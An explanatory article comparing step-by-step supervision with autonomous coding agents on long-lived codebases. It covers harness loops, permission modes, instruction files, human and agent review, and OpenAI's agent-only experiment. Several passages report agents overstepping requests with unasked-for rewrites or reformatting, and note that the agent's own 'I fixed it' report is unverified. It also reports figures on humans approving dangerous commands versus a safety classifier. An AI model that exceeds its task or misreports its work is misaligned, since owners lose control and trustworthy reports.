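# Coding agents on a mature codebase: step-by-step supervision or free rein

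## What a coding agent does in a repository

A coding agent is a language model that repeatedly reads files, edits them and runs commands until it judges a task done. It works in a repository, the folder that holds a program's files and a record of every earlier change to them. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used examples.

*Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) traces automatic help for programmers from 1990s editors that suggested the next name to type, through GitHub Copilot in 2021, to the command-line agents of 2024 and 2025. These agents take a description of a task and work through the repository until they finish or hit an obstacle. Anthropic distinguishes agents from chat assistants, which return text that the programmer has to put into the files by hand. An agent edits the files itself while the programmer watches, redirects it or steps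 away.

Owners of long-lived software, meaning the people or teams who are responsible for the code and will have to maintain it, disagree about when a person should step in. Some give the agent one small change at a time and read every changed line. Others give it a goal and let it edit, test and often merge by itself. The agent and its tools are much the same either way.

### One turn of the loop

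UT Austin's course slides *Coding agent fundamentals* give a sample request for fixing a command-line search tool that crashes on empty searches. The agent should make empty searches print no results and return 0 (the exit code for success), leave all other searches unchanged, and ask before changing the tool's contract (the commands and outputs that other programs rely on).

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes what happens next in Codex. The software around the model, part of what programmers call its harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working folder and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as running a command and reporting the output. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output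 to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call. Bolin calls everything from the user's request to the final message one turn, which can contain hundreds of tool calls.

For the search bug, the model might call a text search tool to find the function, read the file, edit a few lines, run the tests, read a failure, edit again and rerun the tests. The UT Austin slides show one such prompt starting six processes: a text search, a narrow test run, a look at the changes so far, two automatic code checkers and the full test suite. Nothing on the disk changes until the harness runs a tool, so the harness can also check permissions before running it.

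The turn ends when the model stops calling tools. The basic loop doesn't require any test to run before then, and the same model writes both the fix and the closing message ("I fixed the crash"). In the UT Austin slides, the person is therefore responsible for inspecting the changes and the test output before accepting the work.

### What the model has in front of it

The model works only from its training and the text in its prompt. The context window limits that text. It is the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model can handle in one query, input and output combined. Codex resends the conversation with every query, so each file the agent opens and each test log it collects takes up room. When the total passes a threshold, Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter substitute, a step Bolin calls compaction.

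Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that a compaction summary keeps the user's requests and key pieces of code but may drop detailed instructions from early in the conversation. An instruction such as "Ask before changing the contract" could be lost this way. A new session starts without the previous conversation, so a correction the owner typed on Monday has no effect in Tuesday's session unless somebody, or the agent's own memory feature, saved it to a file.

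Instruction files give a coding agent the information one would give a new teammate, such as how to install the program, how to run the tests, and which style of quotation mark the project prefers. They are ordinary text files kept in the repository. The most common format is AGENTS.md, which more than 60,000 open-source projects use, according to its home page. A large project can put another file in each subfolder. The file closest to the code being edited takes precedence, but a direct request from the user overrides them all. OpenAI's main repository had 88 of these files when they were counted for the home page. Claude Code has its own equivalent, CLAUDE.md.

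These files enter the prompt as text, which influences the model but doesn't guarantee that it will comply. They also go out of date, and according to the UT Austin slides, a stale instruction misleads every later session. A standing instruction can enlarge a task, too. The sample file on the AGENTS.md page includes an instruction to add or update tests for whatever the agent changes, "even if nobody asked". Many owners would welcome those tests, but they make the change longer to read.

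### When the agent must stop and ask

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes two controls that determine what an agent can do unattended. The sandbox limits what the agent's commands can technically reach. By default, Codex on a programmer's own machine can write only inside the current project and has no network access. The approval policy determines when the agent must ask for permission, and OpenAI lists three common ones: under `untrusted`, Codex asks before running any command outside a trusted set; under `on-request`, it works freely inside the sandbox and asks when it needs to go beyond it; and under `never`, it does not ask.

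Claude Code has several modes that determine how much it can do without the user's approval. According to Anthropic, in Manual mode it stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. "Accept edits" lets it change files in the working folder without asking, for people who would rather review all the changes afterwards. In plan mode, it explores the code and writes a proposal but normally doesn't edit the source until the user approves. In auto mode, a second model, a classifier, decides whether to allow actions and blocks those that look risky or go beyond the request. A bypass mode removes nearly all the approval prompts.

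In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and explained why in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users were approving 97% of permission prompts, though that rate alone proves little because most prompts concern harmless commands. So the company had a research vendor put 1,053 paid testers through a coding session and, partway through, replace the text of one prompt with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, so the gap may well be smaller for people working on their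 own code. Those limitations don't explain the fall in refusals within a session as easily.

The same announcement reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, a more encouraging figure for human attention. People seem to push back far more when deciding whether a change is the right one than when deciding whether a particular command may run.

All of these controls apply to an agent's actions. They can stop it from deleting a database or publishing a password, and they matter most where nobody can undo the damage. Claude Code, for example, can rewind its edits to files but not its changes to a remote system. The controls do not establish that the code is correct, because a safe command can still write a faulty line.

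### From diff to merge

Any bad line shows up in the diff, the line-by-line record of what a change adds and removes. The diff for the empty search might show four lines added and one removed. The programmer or the agent saves the change on a branch, a parallel copy of the code, then opens a pull request, which proposes the change for review before anyone merges it into the main code.

Opening the pull request usually starts continuous integration (CI), a service that builds the program and runs its test suite, the automatic checks that compare the program's behaviour with what its developers expect. A person or another model may also read the diff and comment on it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that an automated Claude reviewer at the company now checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they can merge. If the change meets the project's conditions, a person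 or an automated process merges it into the code from which the next release will be built.

Each project sets its own conditions for merging a change. One may require a named person to approve every pull request, while another may merge whatever passes CI. OpenAI advises Codex users to work on a separate branch, review the diff and treat the agent's output like any other pull request. For people who use plan mode, the UT Austin slides distinguish between approving a plan, which settles whether the change is the right one to make, and approving the diff, which settles whether the agent made it. According to the slides, the usual failure is to accept the diff because one liked the plan. They recommend deciding before the first edit which evidence will count.

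### What age adds

In an empty repository, nearly everything the agent writes is new, and if the search tool returns 1 where it should return 0, nobody relies on either value yet. A mature codebase has years of history and real users, some of whom depend on undocumented behaviour. For example, a customer's nightly script may treat the search tool's failure on an empty query as the signal that there is nothing to do. Once the tool returns 0, the script carries on and does the wrong thing. This is a regression, meaning that a change broke something that used to work. The project's own tests could all still pass, because the script is on the customer's machine.

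The code also follows conventions, some of them unwritten, and contains odd passages that are there for good reasons. For example, an apparently wasteful two-second pause before reconnecting might be there because a supplier's server once dropped clients that came back too quickly, and the engineer who discovered this might have since left. If the reason is not in the code, the change history or an instruction file, it will not reach the model's context window, however large the window is. A new engineer would not know the reason either, but could ask colleagues and would remember the answer next month.

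The UT Austin slides warn that agents tend to make this worse by calling the existing code a mess at the start of a session, then using that to justify a rewrite nobody requested. The slides attribute this to training that rewards confident, take-charge answers. The warning comes from an experienced teacher, but the slides don't measure how often this happens.

The other difference is the owner, since whoever merges the change will be reading it again in two years, when something near it breaks. Michels and colleagues suspect that the age of the code explains much of the disagreement among studies of AI-assisted programming. They conjecture that programmers benefit from these tools on new code but benefit less, or are even worse off, on old code. They state that none of the studies they collected was designed to test this.

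### Four settings

The owner of a codebase can choose at least four settings independently when using a coding agent: the size of the task, when a person looks at the work, what that person reads, and what decides the merge. Supervised editing, free-rein execution and vibe coding are three combinations of these settings rather than points on a single scale.

| | Size of the task | When a person looks | What the person reads | What decides the merge |
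|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised editing | One small change | Before accepting each change | Every changed line | The owner's approval |
| Free-rein execution | A whole goal, perhaps hours of work | At the start, then when the agent finishes or asks | Reports and test results, often none of the code | Tests, automatic rules or a second agent, often with no person |
| Vibe coding | Any | Whenever the program runs | The program's behaviour | Whether the program seems to work |

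Many real arrangements fall between the rows. Anthropic's announcement of auto mode mentions Nuro, a self-driving company, whose research agents work overnight and hand over finished pull requests for review in the morning. The task is large and nobody checks on it for hours, but a person still reviews the result. The permission mode also doesn't determine how closely a programmer supervises the agent, since someone in Manual mode can approve forty edits without reading any of them, and someone in auto mode can read the whole diff line by line before merging it.

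Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, coined the term "vibe coding" in a post on X on 2 February 2025 to describe a way of programming in which you "forget that the code even exists". He has also described a much more watchful routine for code he cares about. Collins English Dictionary later made "vibe coding" its word of the year. In March 2025, the programmer Simon Willison argued that code written entirely by a model is not vibe coding if a person has reviewed, tested and understood all of it, a distinction that Michels and colleagues adopt. The Rust project, which maintains a programming language, has since explicitly banned "vibecoded" contributions.

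Not everyone keeps to Willison's boundary. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 266 sources and found that they differ on how much review vibe coding involves. Its minimum definition therefore leaves review out, and requires only that the developer state the intent mainly in ordinary language and that a model write and revise the code. Its stricter definition, Karpathy's, adds that the developer does little or no line-by-line reading and accepts the result mainly from how the program behaves. Only the stricter definition fixes the last two settings, so it is the useful one for comparing ways of working. It leaves the first two open, since a developer can vibe-code in tiny steps, checking the screen after every prompt, and never see the code.

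The same caution applies to the figures that companies publish about how much of their code AI writes. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI writes 75% of the company's new code, as Keegan reported for Sherwood News. Both companies sell coding agents and were describing their own work. The percentages also measure only how much code AI wrote, not how closely anyone supervised it. Pichai added that engineers approve all of the code, and Anthropic describes its engineers as directing and reviewing, but an engineer can approve code after reading it for an hour or after only checking that CI passed.

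## How supervised editing works, and the case for it

Karpathy's routine for supervised editing dates from April 2025, less than three months after his post on vibe coding. He meant it for code he "actually and professionally" cares about.

### Karpathy's routine

*Coding with LLMs* (2025), a blog post that reproduces Karpathy's text, gives these steps:

1. Put everything relevant into the model's context. In a small project, that can mean every file.
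2. Describe the next single, concrete change. Ask for a few possible approaches with their pros and cons, and no code yet.
3. Choose one approach and ask for a first draft.
4. Review the draft. Look up any unfamiliar functions in their documentation, ask for explanations and changes, and if necessary wind back and try another approach.
5. Test it.
6. Commit it, which saves the change to the project's history.

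He then asks the model what to do next and starts again.

Karpathy asks for approaches before code because there are nearly always several ways to make a change, and he doesn't trust the model to choose well. A few short proposals also take less time to read than a draft built on the wrong approach. He takes the fourth step partly to understand the functions he is about to depend on. He compares the model to an over-eager intern who knows everything about software but has little taste, and recommends keeping it on "a very tight leash".

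A coding agent can find files and run tests itself, so in steps 1 and 5 the owner only has to name files the agent might miss and read the test output. The owner still chooses the approach and reviews the draft.

In October 2025 Karpathy said agents had been unhelpful on nanochat, his 8,000-line project for training a small chat model. He complained that they kept misreading his unusual code as the more typical code they had seen on the internet, according to a post that Willison collected. By January 2026 he had gone, in a few weeks, from writing about 80% of his code by hand or with autocomplete to having agents write about 80% of it. But in the same note, which *Claude Code #4* reproduces, he still advised watching agents "like a hawk" on any code one cares about. Their mistakes had changed from syntax errors to "subtle conceptual errors", which were harder to see. Most often the model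 had made a wrong assumption and carried on without checking it.

Karpathy stopped typing most of his code but still reads what the agent writes, at least when the code matters to him. The note only partly defends supervised editing, since it also recommends giving an agent criteria for success and letting it loop until it meets them, which is how free-rein execution works.

### Later refinements

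When Christoph Nakazawa, a developer of open-source JavaScript tools, has an agent fix a bug, he gives it a way to reproduce the bug and makes it write a failing test before it changes anything else. Otherwise, he writes in *Modern Engineering Values*, models tend to fix the wrong thing, fix it the wrong way or write the wrong test.

The order matters because a test written after the fix passes the first time anyone runs it. It may pass because the fix works, or because the test never exercised the bug. If the test fails on the old code and passes on the new code, the owner knows that the change made the difference. (The rest of the test suite still has to show that the change broke nothing else, as far as it can.)

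Nakazawa was using a much stronger model than Karpathy had in April 2025, and he too recommends a "tight leash". He says he reviews all code, but also that he sometimes ships code he hasn't studied closely, if the tests and structure look good and the code is in a less critical area that he can easily change. For that code, he has moved away from supervised editing in the strict sense. He now examines handwritten code more sceptically than agents' code.

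Addy Osmani, who was working on Gemini at Google, described a more conventional version in *My LLM coding workflow going into 2026* (2026). He writes a specification with the model's help and breaks it into small tasks. He asks for one task at a time and tests the result before asking for the next. He commits after each task so that he never has far to go back when something goes wrong. If the agent writes something convoluted, he has it add comments explaining the code or rewrites it more simply himself, and he merges only code he understands.

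Edward Yang, a PyTorch developer who blogs as ezyang, gives the fullest account of reading the model's code. In *AI-assisted programming for spmd_types*, he describes building a tool that checks distributed PyTorch programs for errors. It was his first new project written entirely by AI that he was willing to answer for as he does for code he writes by hand. He warns that the method involves reading every line the model produces.

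Yang reads the agent's code as if he were writing it himself. Whenever a line surprises him because it isn't what he would have written, he sends the agent a question ("Why did you do it this way?") or a specific correction. When code confuses him, he has the agent explain or rewrite it, which is faster than working it out himself. He runs other tasks while the agent is writing, but he gives the reading his full attention, and the reading is the bottleneck. After submitting the diff, he clears the agent's context before starting the next change.

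He also says the method depends on his being able to write the code from scratch, hold the whole design in his head, and not worry about the cost of tokens. The first two conditions are easier to meet in a new project than in a twenty-year-old one, where often nobody can hold the whole design in their head. Yang still applies much of the same approach to PyTorch, a mature codebase. In *Code review as human alignment, in the era of LLMs* (2025), he writes that if he can't easily follow a fix, he tells the model to try another way until the diff is "obviously correct".

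Supervision sometimes means pushing the agent to keep going. In August 2026 Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, used an AI to track down a bug in one of the kernel's graphics drivers. He wrote in a commit message, quoted by Willison, that the AI was "ready to give up several times", but it kept adding debugging code and analysing the results when he pushed it.

### An illustration: adding a timeout

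This example is invented. Suppose a team maintains an old HTTP library, which other programs use to fetch web pages. Its `get()` function waits for as long as the server takes to reply, and users have asked for a way to give up after a set time. The owner starts with a narrow prompt:

> Add an optional `timeout` argument to `get()` in `client.py`. It is the longest time, in seconds, to wait for the server to send data. Before you edit `client.py`, write a test for this, run it, show me the failure and stop.

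The agent writes this test:

```python
def test_get_gives_up_on_a_slow_server():
    with slow_server(delay=2) as url:
        with pytest.raises(TimeoutError):
            get(url, timeout=0.5)
```

The test starts a server that takes two seconds to answer, and passes only if `get()` times out first. It fails because `get()` doesn't have an argument called `timeout` yet. Any test that used the new argument would fail the same way, even a useless one. So the owner asks the agent to make `get()` accept the argument but ignore it for now, then run the test again. This time the call waits two seconds and returns the page, and the test fails because no timeout occurred, which is the failure the owner wanted to see.

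The owner then tells the agent to make the test pass. Compared with the last commit, `client.py` now looks like this, where a minus sign marks a removed line and a plus sign an added one:

```diff
-def get(url, headers=None):
+def get(url, headers=None, timeout=30):
     host, port, path = _split(url)
-    sock = _open(host, port)
+    sock = _open_connection(host, port)
+    sock.settimeout(timeout)
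     _send(sock, "GET", path, headers)
     return _read_reply(sock)

-def _open(host, port):
+def _open_connection(host, port):
     return socket.create_connection((host, port))
```

The agent has also reformatted a second file, `headers.py`, replacing single quotation marks with double ones on 140 lines. The new test passes, and so does the rest of the suite. The owner reads the diff and attaches comments to particular lines:

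- `timeout=30`: "The default has to be no timeout. Some users hold a request open for hours, waiting for events."
- `_open_connection`: "Please restore the old name. Two plug-ins import `_open`."
- `headers.py`: "Unrelated to this change. Revert the whole file."

A default timeout of 30 seconds would cut off users of this library who never asked for a timeout, though it would be sensible in a new library. The tests can't detect the problem because every test server replies within a few seconds. The owner hadn't mentioned those users in the prompt and remembered them only on seeing the number 30.

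The helper function's new name is arguably clearer, and the leading underscore is meant to mark the function as private, but two plug-ins use it anyway. The new quotation marks are harmless, but 140 changed lines make it harder to spot the few that matter, and anyone who later looks up why a line in `headers.py` last changed would find a commit about timeouts.

The owner sends all three comments back in one prompt. The agent restores `headers.py` and the helper's old name, which leaves this:

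```diff
-def get(url, headers=None):
+def get(url, headers=None, timeout=None):
     host, port, path = _split(url)
     sock = _open(host, port)
+    if timeout is not None:
+        sock.settimeout(timeout)
     _send(sock, "GET", path, headers)
     return _read_reply(sock)
```

The test that failed before the change still passes, and so does the full suite. The owner commits the change and its test with the message "Add optional timeout to get(); default still waits indefinitely". A line about the long-running requests goes into the instruction file, so the next session starts with that information.

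Adding three lines of library code took four prompts, and an owner who knew the library well might have typed the lines faster. But without the reading, the thirty-second default would have shipped in the next release.

### How experienced developers worked in 2025

The best evidence on how widely professionals work this way comes from *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025). Between August and October 2025, the researchers observed 13 developers and surveyed another 99, all with at least three years of professional experience. Each observed developer spent 45 minutes working on their own task with their usual agent while thinking aloud, then answered questions for half an hour.

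The researchers counted the steps, or separate instructions, that the agent carried out for each prompt. The median was 1.8, and the averages for individual developers ranged from 1.0 to 5.0. Two developers had built plans of 70 and 71 steps with an agent's help but never let it execute more than 6 at a time. But two others had the agent carry out as many as 12 and 13 steps from a single prompt.

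A developer can give an agent the whole plan but limit it to one step at a time. In one observed prompt, a developer asked for a feature that lets users score annotations from 1 to 4 and listed three steps: change the data format, add the keyboard shortcuts and draw the scores on the screen. The developer ended by telling the agent to "do just step 1 now".

Nine of the 13 developers carefully reviewed every change the agent made, and all nine were working in a field they knew. Five asked the agent to correct what they didn't like, and the other four edited the code by hand. Three others were working in a field they didn't know and didn't necessarily read the code. They supervised more loosely, by watching the agent's decisions and the program's behaviour, and two of them refused extra packages the agent proposed to install. The remaining developer did the coding himself and used the agent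 mainly to explain the architecture.

People seem to read code closely when they can judge it. Most owners of a mature codebase can judge its code, at least in the parts they work on regularly.

In the survey, respondents reported modifying the agent's code about half the time, and 50 of the 99 mentioned deciding the requirements and the design themselves. Huang and colleagues also went through the written answers and counted how many people called agents suitable or unsuitable for each kind of work:

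| Kind of work | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Small or simple tasks | 33 | 1 |
| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 |
| Writing tests | 19 | 2 |
| Writing code in one go, with no changes or checking | 5 | 23 |
| Fitting into existing or legacy code | 3 | 17 |
| Business logic or work that needs domain knowledge | 2 | 15 |
| Replacing human expertise or decisions | 0 | 12 |

None of the 99 respondents said that agents were suitable for fully autonomous work, and one wrote that they "never let the agent be completely autonomous". This is weaker evidence than 99 explicit rejections would be, because the answers were free text and most respondents didn't discuss every kind of work. Five people were content with agents writing code in one go without checking, which is a step toward full autonomy.

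The researchers found their respondents by emailing 4,141 GitHub users connected with AI-related projects, about 6% of whom replied. People who follow AI projects are presumably more willing than most to let an agent run by itself, so the absence of support for full autonomy among them is, if anything, more striking. The observed group was small, nearly all of its members came through the researchers' own networks, and only five were working on production software. People may also read more carefully when a researcher is watching.

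A bigger problem is that all the data predate December 2025, when, according to Karpathy, coding agents went from basically not working to basically working. Huang and colleagues expect their central finding to last, but concede that better agents may reduce the need for line-by-line review. Their study is good evidence of what experienced developers chose to do with the agents of 2025, but much weaker evidence of whether they were right, because it didn't measure whether those who read everything ended up with better software.

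### Why defenders read every line

A person has to answer for the code, because an agent can't. Some of the largest open-source projects have written this into their rules. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line that certifies a contributor's legal right to submit the code. The person submitting the code must review everything the AI generated, add their own sign-off and take "full responsibility for the contribution".

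The LLVM project, which develops widely used tools for building compilers, has a similar policy. Contributors may use any tool they like, but they must read all the generated code before asking anyone else to review it, and they should be able to answer questions about it. The project bans agents that act in its repositories without human approval, except for one bot that maintains build files. The policy is partly about fairness, because a contributor can send an agent's unread output with very little effort, while the reviewer spends an hour on it. LLVM therefore asks that a contribution be worth more to the project than the time spent reviewing it.

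Willison held in March 2025 that anyone who puts their name to code should be confident that they understand how and why it works, ideally well enough to explain it to somebody else. One could object that accountability for work doesn't normally require inspecting all of it, since the head of an engineering department answers for thousands of lines that he or she has never seen. On Willison's view, though, a department head can rely on the engineer who wrote the code to understand it. When an agent writes the code, there may be no such person unless the owner reads it.

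Osmani has since tied accountability less closely to reading the code. In January 2026 he reviewed code line by line and called himself "the accountable engineer". In October, in a passage that Willison quotes, he and two co-authors described how the Claude Code team reviews code. They care about what could go wrong with a change and which check, automated or human, would catch it, and they call "did a human read the code?" an "imprecise proxy" for those questions.

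The argument from unwritten context applies more specifically to mature codebases. Yang gives the example of defensive code in PyTorch, where models tend to wrap everything in error handling and check a variable's type even when the rest of the system guarantees it. Whether such a check is needed depends on rules that hold across the whole system, so a reader who doesn't know those rules can't tell. Since an agent won't carry them over from one session to the next, Yang thinks the team has to maintain a shared idea of what the system should do.

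Writing the rules down in instruction files helps, but the owner would have to know in advance which of many unwritten facts the next task will need. *Sharp Tools* (Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that people don't. The researchers watched 19 Microsoft developers use an agent on 33 open issues in repositories to which they had already contributed. The developers included knowledge of their own, such as a project convention, in 49% of the prompts that asked for new code and in 65% of those that asked the agent to revise its code. Like the owner in the timeout example, many apparently thought of the relevant fact only when they saw a draft that got it wrong.

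Kumar and colleagues also come closest to comparing the two ways of working. Developers who split an issue into parts and gave the agent one part at a time resolved 83% of their issues, while those who handed over the whole issue at once resolved 38%. However, the developers chose their own approach, and one said he handed over whole issues when they were self-contained and gave more guidance on the rest. The developers who went step by step also read the existing code more often, so they may simply have put in more effort. The sessions lasted about an hour and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now several generations old. The researchers warn against generalising from so few cases.

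Defenders also argue that correcting an agent early takes less work. Thoughtworks' *The role of developer skills in agentic coding* (2025) is a memo by a programmer at the consultancy who had spent several months using agents, almost entirely on existing code. Even in successful sessions, the programmer "intervened, corrected and steered all the time". During one migration, for example, the agent tried to convert every component of the user interface at once. Converting one component first and connecting it to the rest of the system would have shown much sooner whether the approach worked.

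The memo sorts mistakes by how long they take to surface. Code that doesn't run wastes a few minutes and rarely gets committed. A brute-force fix, such as giving a build more memory without asking why it needs so much, reaches colleagues a few days later, and they have to diagnose the underlying problem without knowing the history. Duplicated components and redundant tests may go unnoticed for months because everything still works. The programmer found that more than twenty years of experience mattered most for catching these mistakes. The main codebase the memo mentions has only about 15,000 lines. The memo dates from March 2025, so the individual failures may be rarer today, but the order in which they surface doesn't depend on the model.

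But agents have also made late corrections faster. Yang throws away whole drafts without regret because he didn't type them, and he says an architectural change that once took him a day now takes half an hour. If an agent can redo twenty steps in a few minutes, a mistake in the second step may not matter much. Early correction still saves someone from having to read all twenty steps to find the mistake, and it limits the damage when the mistake has already reached users.

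The last argument is that reading the code keeps its owner able to maintain it. For Yang this is the main purpose of his method, and he insists that people "can't offload understanding to an AI". Willison reported in February 2026 that he was getting lost in some of his own projects after adding whole features without reviewing them. Yang extends the argument to teams. When a colleague submits an agent's code with needless defensive checks, he sends his comments to the colleague, even though he could paste them straight into the agent and have the checks removed. He does this because they evidently disagree about how the system works, and the disagreement would come up again in the next change.

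Yang worries less about bugs than about decisions that are hard to reverse, such as the interfaces that other programs use and the boundaries between modules, though he admits that one can judge those decisions without reading every line. He thinks the best models already make fewer small, local mistakes than people do, and a bug in one function is easy to fix once somebody finds it. Osmani's case in January depended much more on catching errors. He thought AI-written code needed extra scrutiny because it can look convincing while hiding flaws. If automated checks turn out to catch those flaws as reliably as a person does, Osmani's reason for reading every line largely disappears, while Yang's remains.

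## How free-rein execution works, and the case for it

Yang reads an agent's code so that he keeps understanding it. A small team at OpenAI deliberately gave this up and instead put the time into the agent's documents, its tools and the checks its code has to pass.

Ryan Lopopolo, who ran the experiment, began by banning handwritten code, so the only way to get anything done was through Codex. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes the first five months, and Lopopolo has since added much of the detail in talks and interviews.

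### What the OpenAI team built

The first commit went into an empty repository in late August 2025. Five months later the repository held about a million lines, and the team, which had grown from three engineers to seven, had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Their product, a desktop program that runs agents on office work, had hundreds of users inside OpenAI and some testers outside it. Codex wrote all of the code, including the tests, the CI configuration and the company's dashboards for the product. People decided what to build, turned user feedback into requirements for the next version, and checked the results.

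Lopopolo estimates that this took about a tenth of the time that writing the code by hand would have taken. Nobody wrote it by hand for comparison, and he works for the company that sells Codex. He told Aakash in *How PMs ship 100K lines of code at OpenAI, with Ryan Lopopolo* that about 250,000 of the million lines are Markdown, a plain-text format for documentation and prompts, rather than program code.

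The team averaged 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day. In Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, a podcast interview, Lopopolo gives the same daily rate for the end of December and says it rose to between five and ten in January with a new model, GPT-5.2. Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026), a write-up of another interview, reports a rise from 3.5 per week to 70. The starting figure must be a slip, because even seven engineers at 3.5 a week would have merged only about 540 pull requests in five months.

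### What surrounds the agents

The team first tried putting everything an agent should know into one big AGENTS.md. The file crowded the task out of the context window, agents missed important rules, and people stopped maintaining it. Its replacement is about 100 lines long and consists mostly of pointers to a `docs` folder, which holds design documents, product specifications, finished and unfinished plans, a list of known technical debt, and a quality grade for each part of the program. All of it is under version control, like the code.

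Automatic checks keep the folder's documents consistent. If an agent edits one document without updating the others that link to it, the build fails. Another agent regularly searches for documents that no longer match the code and opens pull requests to correct them. When the engineers make a decision in Slack, they can mention Codex in the thread and have it add the decision to the repository.

This is a serious answer to the problem of unwritten knowledge, but the team was unusually well placed to use it. They had only a few months of decisions to record, and everyone who had made them was still there. In a twenty-year-old program, many of the people who made the decisions will have left long before anyone thought of writing them down for agents.

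The agents can also run what they write. Each task gets its own copy of the program, which the agent can start, click through with a browser's debugging tools, and measure by searching the logs and timings. An engineer can ask for the program to start in under 800 milliseconds, and the agent can check the result itself. The team also wanted every build to finish within a minute so that agents could test often, and it switched build systems three times in a week to achieve this.

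By February 2026, according to Lopopolo, an agent could take a bug from report to merge on a single prompt:

1. It starts the program, reproduces the bug and records a video of the failure.
2. It writes a fix, drives the program again and records a second video showing that the bug is gone.
3. It opens a pull request and responds to comments from agents and people.
4. It repairs any failed build and merges the change, turning to a person only when the decision needs human judgement.

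Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at Thoughtworks, objects in *Harness Engineering* (2026) that nearly everything in the report serves the internal quality of the code, and that verification of what the program does is missing. The videos partly answer this by showing that one bug is gone, but the agent that wrote the fix also chose what to film, and a recording of the repaired screen doesn't show whether other screens still work. According to AI Engineer's *Harness Engineering* (2026), a summary of one of Lopopolo's talks, the team's agents were at first poor at testing the finished program because they had neither the tools nor the instructions to download and launch it.

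Most of the rules concern structure. Each area of the program has the same six layers, from data types to the user interface, and code may depend on other layers in only one direction. Anything several areas share, such as login, must enter through a single interface. Lopopolo says companies usually put off this kind of architecture until they have hundreds of engineers. His team of seven ended up with 750 separate packages, so that an agent could make most changes after reading only a small part of the code.

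Linters, which are programs that check code without running it, enforce these rules on every change. Codex wrote the linters as well, and the team had their error messages explain the remedy. One of Lopopolo's examples is a rule that every network call needs a timeout. The wording below is invented, but such a message might read:

```
packages/billing/service/invoices.ts, line 41
Error: network call without a timeout.
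Use fetchWithTimeout() from packages/http instead of fetch().
To choose a value, see docs/RELIABILITY.md, "Timeouts".
```

The agent gets this text only when it breaks the rule, so the rule takes up no room in the context window until then. Even if compaction has removed an earlier instruction about timeouts, the check will still fail whenever an agent forgets a timeout.

### Review by other agents

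Before a change merges, the agent that wrote it reviews its own diff and asks other agents to review it too. It answers their comments, edits the code and asks again until no reviewer objects. The team keeps lists of rules in the repository, for example one for reliability and another for front-end architecture, and each reviewer checks the diff against a different list. A CI job starts all the reviewers whenever the agent pushes a new version.

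At first the review loop didn't always end, because the authoring agent gave way to every comment. Lopopolo explained to Latent Space that the team then told the reviewers to lean towards merging and not to raise minor problems, and let the authoring agent postpone or reject comments. He had noticed that his own review comments, which he usually meant for later, could double the size of a change if somebody took them literally.

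So when the reviewers are "satisfied" depends on how strict the team has told them to be. The team has to balance missed faults against endless revision, and the OpenAI team hasn't published any count of the faults its reviewers catch or miss.

Someone who doesn't trust one agent to write the code might also fairly ask why they should trust others to review it. Julien Danjou, an engineer who uses the same method outside OpenAI, gives a good answer in *Agents Write My Code. Agents Review It. I Referee*. When he wrote it, he hadn't read a full diff line by line in weeks. He doesn't trust any single reviewer, and he accepts that agents built on the same model share its blind spots. But he argues that a reviewer is useful if it points out one thing worth a second look, whereas the agent writing the code has to get everything right at once. He therefore has many agents look for problems in each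 change from different angles, and tolerates the false alarms.

Danjou admits he can't show that the agents catch more than he would. He no longer reads the code line by line, but he still supervises through two safeguards that don't depend on the agents. He has written or at least read the automatic checks himself, and he looks at every change before it merges to see whether it fits what the company knows but never wrote down, such as the fact that a customer left because of an earlier version of the same feature.

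At OpenAI, people may review a pull request but don't have to, and they do most of their reading after the merge. When a test fails at random, the agents usually run it again later instead of holding up the change. The "0% human review" in the podcast's headline is true only up to the merge, because a person still starts each release and has to approve a quick trial of the program before it goes to users.

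### What went wrong

For the first month and a half, the work took ten times as long as it would have taken Lopopolo himself. He blames the agent's environment more than the model, although the early models were also much weaker. For instance, he wanted an agent to read the Slack channel where alerts arrive, but it had no access to Slack. To give it access, the team first needed a way to manage passwords, and before that, rules for handling secrets safely. A chain of prerequisites like this could be six or eight steps long before anyone could start on the original task.

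Then the code began to deteriorate, because agents copy the patterns they find in a repository, including the bad ones. Once the third engineer had joined, pull requests were arriving faster than the team could review them. The engineers began spending every Friday removing what they called "AI slop", but they couldn't keep up, so they wrote down their standards as "golden principles". For example, agents must use the shared helper functions instead of writing new ones, and they must not guess at the shape of incoming data.

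Agents now scan the code against these principles on a schedule, update the quality grades and open small pull requests to fix the problems they find. A person can review most of these in under a minute, and they then merge automatically. According to Tessl, the next scan takes into account which proposals people accepted or rejected. Lopopolo compares bad code to a high-interest loan, which is cheaper to pay off a little every day. He later told Aakash that there was basically no slop in the codebase, which can only be true of the period after the Fridays.

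Some of the rescue work still needed an engineer to look at the code. The team's designer had Codex build a feature for running tasks on a schedule, mainly to test how it would look to users. The agent put part of the scheduler in the user interface code, where it didn't belong. Lopopolo saw this and thought he would regret it later, so the team removed the whole change. After that, the designer built working screens with no backend until the team knew whether users wanted the feature. Nothing automatic had stopped the mistake, but the rules that should have prevented it were only half finished then, so it may not happen again.

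He also steers some kinds of work far more closely than others. In the Latent Space interview, he says he interrupts the agent most on products with no existing screens to copy from and on the hardest refactorings (reorganising code without changing what it does).

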